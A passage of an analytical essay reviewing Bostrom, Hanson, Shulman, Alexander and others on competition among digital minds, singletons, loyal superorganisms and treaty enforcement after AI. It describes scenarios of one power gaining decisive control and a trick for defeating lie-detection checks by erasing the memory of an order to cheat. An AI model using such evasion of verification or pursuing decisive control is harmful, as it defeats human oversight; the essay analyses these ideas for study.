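Apart from this relentless competition, the argument needs two premises. The first, which is plausible but untested, is that a human-like mind is not the most efficient way to organise mental work. Bostrom supports it mostly by pointing out that nobody has shown otherwise. Human minds had to be built from neurons inside a skull, and it would be a coincidence if the same design were still the best once engineers could copy parts and connect them freely. But he admits that an arithmetic module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to the module that makes decisions, which would make outsourcing almost unworkable.

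The other premise, that neither the modules nor the networks they form are conscious, has less support. Bostrom points out that people generally don't believe a company or a country has experiences of its own, and that nobody thinks a surgeon wrongs a malfunctioning piece of brain by removing it. But modules that constantly exchanged signals at high speed might be much more like a brain than like a company. In the Econlib comments on Caplan's list, a reader suggested that anyone able to emulate a brain could remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out with that result. His reply gives reason to doubt that consciousness could easily be removed from emulations, but it has little bearing on minds built from scratch.

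Alexander had reacted to the same page of Bostrom's book in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He was fairly sure that competition between minds that can edit themselves would eliminate love, art, family and everything else that gives no competitive advantage. His one hope, which he called crackpottery, was that patterns in the economy's activity might start to replicate, evolve and eventually think, much as life arose from chemistry.

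### Can evolution be trusted to keep what people value?

Before the book, Bostrom (2004) presented the outsourcing story in *The Future of Human Evolution* as the first of two scenarios, called "The Mindless Outsourcers". In the second, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, but humour, sex, sport, friendship and philosophy have vanished because they do nothing for productivity. The remaining work is drab and repetitive, and improves the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

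Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agents" for those who remain conscious and keep doing things for their own sake, even when this makes them less efficient. They could lose out to more efficient rivals by dying out, or by surviving in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported far more good lives. This standard is stricter than asking whether existing people remain comfortable.

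He does not predict either scenario. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution can be relied on to produce good results because it has already produced minds, language and science. He objects first that this progress may have been luck. If life began on a million planets, intelligence might appear on 900,000 of them if it evolves easily, or on 1,000 if it hardly ever evolves. Either way, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, and can look back on a long record of success. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can only look back on histories that produced observers.

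In 2004 Bostrom concluded that Earth's record gives the optimistic view no support, but in the book he says more cautiously that it "may" offer little. The caution is justified, because some philosophers hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers, which here would favour the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Bostrom also objects that even if past progress was inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last, and this objection does not depend on how that dispute is settled.

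Art and play do not clearly refute Bostrom, because they may have evolved for uses that are easy to miss. Young animals play to practise skills they will need later, but a worker copied as a trained adult has no need to practise. Music, jokes and dancing may have evolved as signals that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. Future minds may keep such activities if they also need to impress one another.

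Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that digital minds would have extravagant displays worth having. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and digital minds can reproduce without mates. Second, digital minds may have less extravagant ways to prove their worth. A bank already prefers to see an applicant's accounts rather than a Rolex, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, an extravagant display need not be valuable. For example, the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest held ceremonies in which rival chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

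Companies and governments also show off, as Bostrom notes, so display could easily survive the end of sexual reproduction. Auditors are a bigger threat to it, because it is hard to see why anyone would pay for a symphony to prove something that an inspection could establish for less. People who simply liked music would still pay for it, but only if they kept enough money to do so.

### Hanson's more human workers

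*The Age of Em* starts from much the same economy, but its workers are still recognisably people. Hanson still expects emulations to arrive in roughly a century, before minds written from scratch. He also assumes weak regulation, and brains that engineers can copy and tweak but not redesign. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they hold.

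Hanson and Bostrom agree that the era of digital workers would be short. Hanson gives it a year or two, and Bostrom expects emulated researchers, working very fast, to bring about something better than themselves very soon. But a typical emulated worker might think a thousand times faster than a human, so a year or two on the calendar would be millennia of experience for the workers.

Hanson describes ems as having personalities, romances and clans of copies who advise their members. Some ems might suppress their sex drive to save time, but ems would still think much as people do. Caplan objects that if employers can choose which few humans to copy, they will choose the most "robot-like" people, who are humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Hanson would then be wrong to predict em behaviour from that of ordinary people. Caplan finds this reassuring, since docile ems would not rebel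 against humans.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that research on hiring and slave prices puts little emphasis on docility. Docile people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which doesn't. This evidence makes it doubtful that employers would want workers with no personality. It is less effective against Alexander's argument, because he expects employers to start with talented people and then alter them. Hanson's ems stay human largely because he allows only modest alterations. Alexander points out that an em economy would be ideal for discovering stronger ones, because researchers could test a change on thousands of copies and restore any they had damaged.

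Caplan also accuses Hanson of claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind while assuming throughout that ems are as conscious as anyone. Hanson says he writes this way for convenience. In a later exchange reported by Econlib (2017), he argued that ems would soon convince most people that they could feel pain and pleasure, because they would be more articulate and expressive than most humans. He may well be right, but a good copy of an articulate person would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any.

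If digital workers do have feelings, Hanson thinks their lives would be worth living. They would be poor without being hungry, sick or dirty, and since nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would carry little shame. He compares people who reject this future to parents thinking of disowning a child, who he says should first look closely at the child's life. Alexander answers that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty to eat. He concedes that a world of people who love working eighteen hours a day is hard to object to on utilitarian grounds. He still objects, because he values other things and sees no reason to give them up just because his descendants might.

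### Workers that are not emulations

Developers train the leading AI systems of 2026 on text and other data, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson had expected emulations to come first, partly because AI experts he met informally told him that their fields had come only 5–10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. Alexander objected that Hanson had not questioned neuroscientists in the same way, and that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology (the first aeroplanes, for example, did not flap their wings).

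Hanson's social predictions depend most on digital workers being emulations, since he infers how ems would behave from how people behave. Bostrom's use of human happiness data and the case for replacing tired workers also depend on emulation. His comparison of slaves with free workers does not, because it applies to any worker that is cheap to copy. Developers can also train an AI to be compliant instead of searching for a compliant person to emulate. Companies already start and stop copies of AI models as demand changes. Whether stopping a copy resembles death depends on whether the model has any experiences to lose.

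The AI company Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Shulman and Bostrom think machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to reason could have moral status.

Bostrom thought a digital workforce was most likely to be unconscious if it consisted of AIs, whose structure might be very unlike a brain's. Emulations would have to lose their consciousness step by step, whereas an AI economy might never have had any. Alexander's review uses a battery company to illustrate how such an economy could develop. The company replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Automated banks replace its shareholders, and other automated companies that need batteries for their trucks replace its customers. Each change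 saves money, and the economy keeps growing after the last person has gone. But people would have to lose their shares and spending power as well as their jobs, and Alexander says much less about how they would lose the first two.

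## Would one power end up in charge, and is that the only remedy?

The bleak outcomes described so far depend on competition that nobody controls. That competition might not last, because a world that begins with many powers could still end up with one.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that a singleton could stop any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It could also control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

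This definition could cover a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to challenge. It could even cover a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, if they could check who was following it. Once enough people had adopted the code, everyone else would gain by joining, and it might coordinate the whole world without a government. Bostrom had already explained in a 1998 mailing-list message that a singleton could contain many independent minds.

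All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint but each party gains by not doing so. A singleton could end arms races and prevent a race into space in which rival colonists burn most of the resources they find to travel faster.

The chief danger is that the singleton turns out badly. When a country is badly run today, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. A bad world regime would have no neighbours, so none of these checks would apply, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might never fall.

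Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international alliances. The recent record is more mixed. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. A parliament, a tyrant or a shared code of conduct could each count as a singleton, though life under them would be very different. This breadth makes his prediction easier to believe but less informative.

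### A lead of a few days

In the book, Bostrom considers how a singleton might form after the transition. One possibility is a second transition, a technological leap large enough to give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. For example, emulated researchers might invent an AI that improves itself.

Suppose two projects reach superintelligence a few days apart, and neither can dominate the other. Research then runs thousands or even millions of times faster than when humans did it. At a thousand times human speed, a three-day lead equals about eight years of human research, so the leader might complete the next decisive invention before its rival gets close.

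This works only if the rival cannot copy the leader's work. If spying and imitation also speed up a thousandfold, a design that once took a year to copy takes less than nine hours. Bostrom accepts that the leader's advantage would then disappear. The outcome depends on how fast the leap is compared with everything else happening at the time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a smaller acceleration, with AI packing a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a three-day lead equals only a month of normal progress. But that figure covers technology as a whole, including fields where progress depends on slow experiments. Mathematics and computer science would speed up more, so a short lead is most dangerous if the decisive invention requires little more than thought and simulation.

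Bostrom also thinks a power would be more willing to use a decisive advantage after the first transition, because it would have superintelligent advice and less to fear from retaliation. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an attack that destroys the enemy but provokes a response that kills 90% of the attackers. This would be a terrible gamble for people who care about their own survival, but for digital minds that routinely delete and replace themselves, such losses would be close to normal, as long as the survivors could build new hardware.

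### Loyal copies and the size of organisations

Large organisations have advantages of scale, but their members have their own aims, so employees avoid work, officials take bribes and generals plot. Shulman argues that digital minds could escape these conflicts by forming superorganisms, groups so committed to a common goal that members will sacrifice themselves for it.

An owner could test copies of an emulation with staged temptations, inspect the software directly and save a version that had proved loyal. Each copy of that version would work briefly and then be replaced by a fresh one, before experience could change its loyalties. Because the copies accept deletion, a group of these copies could experiment freely on its members and limit its own numbers without a court to enforce this.

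Shulman thinks that when wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other workers for hardware. A country could ban them, but it might then fall behind countries that did not. As evidence that some people would volunteer, he cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He admits the evidence is only indirect, because a member of a superorganism would be dying for copies that already exist alongside it.

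In Bostrom's more general version, the members must share a goal but need not be copies of one another. This requires only a partial solution to the control problem, since the builder must be able to give many agents the same goal, but not necessarily whatever goal it likes. If owners can remove conflicts of interest, firms and states could grow much larger. A state could fill its army, police and civil service with minds of proven loyalty. Shulman imagines one such official for every other resident, which would be enough to protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

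Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that maintaining shared values takes substantial resources and may not help much. Evolution and human institutions have both produced strong loyalty within a body or a small team, and much weaker loyalty within a species or a nation. Minds adapt to the different jobs they do, and there may be no known way to merge what they have learned. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, each may do its job worse than a specialist would. Humans have already evolved to be loyal team members, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

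Hanson adds that property rights and contracts can deliver most of the same gains. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of ems might be somewhat larger than today's, not that a single organisation would cover the world.

This answer works well for firms but less well for armies, because a court can enforce a contract only while armed people obey the court. Soldiers who could never mutiny would make a ruler far more secure at home. But rival states could build equally loyal armies, so loyalty alone does not explain how one state would absorb the rest.

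### Could the powers agree to unite?

Powers that cannot conquer one another might still form a singleton by treaty. They could then avoid wars, test new AI designs carefully instead of rushing them, and guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. An agent that wanted only a limited amount of resources would prefer a guaranteed share to a fight in which it might get nothing.

States already miss many such gains because they cannot tell whether others are keeping their promises. Inspectors are expensive and may steal secrets. Digital minds could also design a weapon entirely in software, which would leave very little for an inspector to find.

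Reliable lie detection would help enforce a treaty, but Bostrom describes a way to defeat it. A leader orders subordinates to break the treaty and hide the evidence, even from the leader. The leader then erases the memory of the order and passes the test without lying. States could prevent this by agreeing to test their officials regularly on whether they intend to cheat, but the tests would have to begin before anyone could set up the trick.

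Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Each member could raise the alarm independently, using public messages too short to contain a hidden code. Afterwards the team would return to an earlier saved state and forget everything else it had seen. This would greatly reduce the risk of spying, which is one of the main reasons states refuse inspections.

Even a treaty violation that everyone can see may go unpunished if the violator gains enough from it. The powers could create an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, and jointly oversee its design so that all could trust it. But an agency that can overrule every power on vital security matters is a singleton. Its builders would face the control problem again, though Bostrom expects them to be better at solving it because they might already be superintelligent.

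They would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose a deal between two powers is worth 100 units and both get nothing without it. One of them publicly makes an unbreakable commitment to reject any share below 99. The other can now have one unit or none, so it does best to accept one. If the second power had first committed to reject anything below 50, a demand for 99 would have been pointless. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, their demands total 149 and the deal fails.

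Humans rarely face this problem in its pure form because they find it hard to make fully binding commitments. Some machines might be able to make them and prove it, which would make committing first extremely valuable. Bostrom hopes that a shared sense of fairness would lead the powers to expect something like an equal split, but he does not claim to know how the bargaining would turn out.

Bostrom concludes that a treaty might create a singleton almost immediately after the transition. If treaty talks failed, one coalition might win a war and form a singleton, or the conflict might never end. He gives less attention to a world of many limited agreements, each of which survives because everyone would lose if it collapsed. He accepts that detecting violations is sometimes enough to make a deal hold, so not every agreement would need an enforcer above the parties.

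### Is a singleton the only way to control evolution?

Whether a singleton is likely and whether the world needs one are separate questions. Bostrom argued in 2004 that if competition would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and do things for their own sake, only a singleton could save them.

Bostrom first considers preventing more efficient rivals to eudaemonic agents from arising. Software can check its copies for errors, so random mutation is not the main problem. But minds also change as they learn, grow and add new abilities, and a society that prevented all such change would stagnate. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to multiply faster. The alternative is to change which agents succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and using the money to support eudaemonic agents.

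A single country that did this would grow more slowly than rivals that did not. Suppose two powers start out equally rich, and the one that supports eudaemonic agents grows by 9% a year while the other grows by 10%. The first power's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 29% after 100 years and to 1% after 500. A power that foresaw this might drop the policy long before it fell that far behind. A singleton would have no outside rival, so it could be less productive without being overtaken.

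Bostrom gives three reasons why eudaemonic agents could not simply pay for their own survival in a free market. More productive rivals might rob them, win favourable laws, or claim unowned resources in space first. The agents' values might change, or their descendants might not share them. Finally, everyone might want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so everyone would leave the cost to others.

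Bostrom also allows for an exception. In a war over resources, eudaemonic agents would probably fight on several sides. If agents could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, those on the winning side might be safe forever. Eudaemonic agents could therefore survive an uncontrolled struggle. But Bostrom counts such an alliance as a kind of singleton, reached by a dangerous route, so the exception does not refute his main claim.

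A stronger reply is that agents with humane values could compete now and enjoy the results later. Shulman compares two civilisations that spread through space from nearby stars. The Locusts care only about expansion, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians could send equally fast probes with an added instruction to start creating those lives once nothing was left to claim. If the extra data slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

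Hanson responded that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another commenter objected that colonists might have to spend everything they gained on defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would reduce this threat, and that colonists could at least use their resources quickly.

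Paul Christiano argues more broadly in *Why might the future be good?* that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they plan to do with them. Natural selection should therefore favour patience over selfishness, much as patient investors end up with more money. Animals don't fit this pattern because they plan poorly and cannot choose their offspring's values. Machine minds might be able to plan well and choose the values of their offspring, and Christiano's median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present.

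A commenter asked whether planners with stable values would be efficient enough to survive, and whether anyone would build them before human values had drifted. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition. He thought people would more likely than not handle this, but put the probability below 90%. Patience also doesn't favor kind planners, because fanatics can be just as patient. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later response to Christiano, ends in deep uncertainty about the answer.

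The case for waiting is strongest when the competition eventually ends, as it does in Shulman's example. On a crowded planet where competition never ends, there may be no safe time to stop saving and enjoy what has been saved. Hanson warns in *On Evolved Values* that people who pursue goals that do not help them reproduce must accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. Waiting also requires descendants who keep their makers' values over very long periods. If engineers could guarantee that, they could also build the loyal organisations and trusted treaty agencies that would make a singleton easier to form.

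### Traps that nobody chose

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) extends Bostrom's worry about competition well beyond digital minds. He uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for any contest in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once one person gives it up, the others have to do the same or lose.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter earns $999 while the rest get $699. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, their profits return to zero.

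Alexander considers an authoritarian society that bans such contests, but thinks it would lose to less restrained outsiders, as Bostrom's local power does. He also recognizes that central control is dangerous ("but then you risk Stalin"). He still hopes for a superintelligence that protects human values everywhere, which he calls a Gardener.

Hanson had already criticised what he called "make-a-god hopes" in his reply to Shulman, and his point about contracts applies here too. The fish farmers could sign an agreement to filter their waste and fine anyone who cheated. The pressure to pollute is also weaker if some owners care about the lake or refuse to deal with polluters. These remedies are common in ordinary life, so Alexander is wrong if he means that only a Gardener can end such contests. His argument is harder to answer when the competitors are the world's strongest powers, because no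 court has authority over them.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch worries about competition between automated companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no person or machine is solely to blame. A robust agent-agnostic process carries on in much the same way no matter who performs each part. Wars and economies are his most obvious examples.

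In one story, fully automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Their activity gradually destroys things people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Replacing one company would change little, because another would face the same pressure to produce.

A commenter asked where an automated company that faithfully served its shareholders would go wrong. It might go wrong as the fish farms do, since each farm can serve its owner perfectly and still help ruin the lake. But those owners would also want a law against pollution, and loyal AI systems could help them pass one, so Critch's story requires political failure as well as competition. His argument is close to the later gradual disempowerment thesis, and it is a reason to study and regulate whole industries as well as individual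 AI systems.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the popular picture of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. They expect intelligence to grow as a society of specialised minds, human and artificial, and want to govern it with rules modelled on organisations and markets, including checks and balances. They keep Bostrom's world of many interacting agents but drop the expectation that one mind will dominate. They disagree with him less than it seems, because his singleton can contain any number of minds. He would call their system a singleton if its rules covered the whole world and nobody could break them.

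Checks and balances also work poorly if the agents checking one another are nearly identical. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake at once, and their confident agreement then looks like independent confirmation. A superorganism would have this weakness, and so would a joint inspection team if both sides had built their inspectors from the same model.
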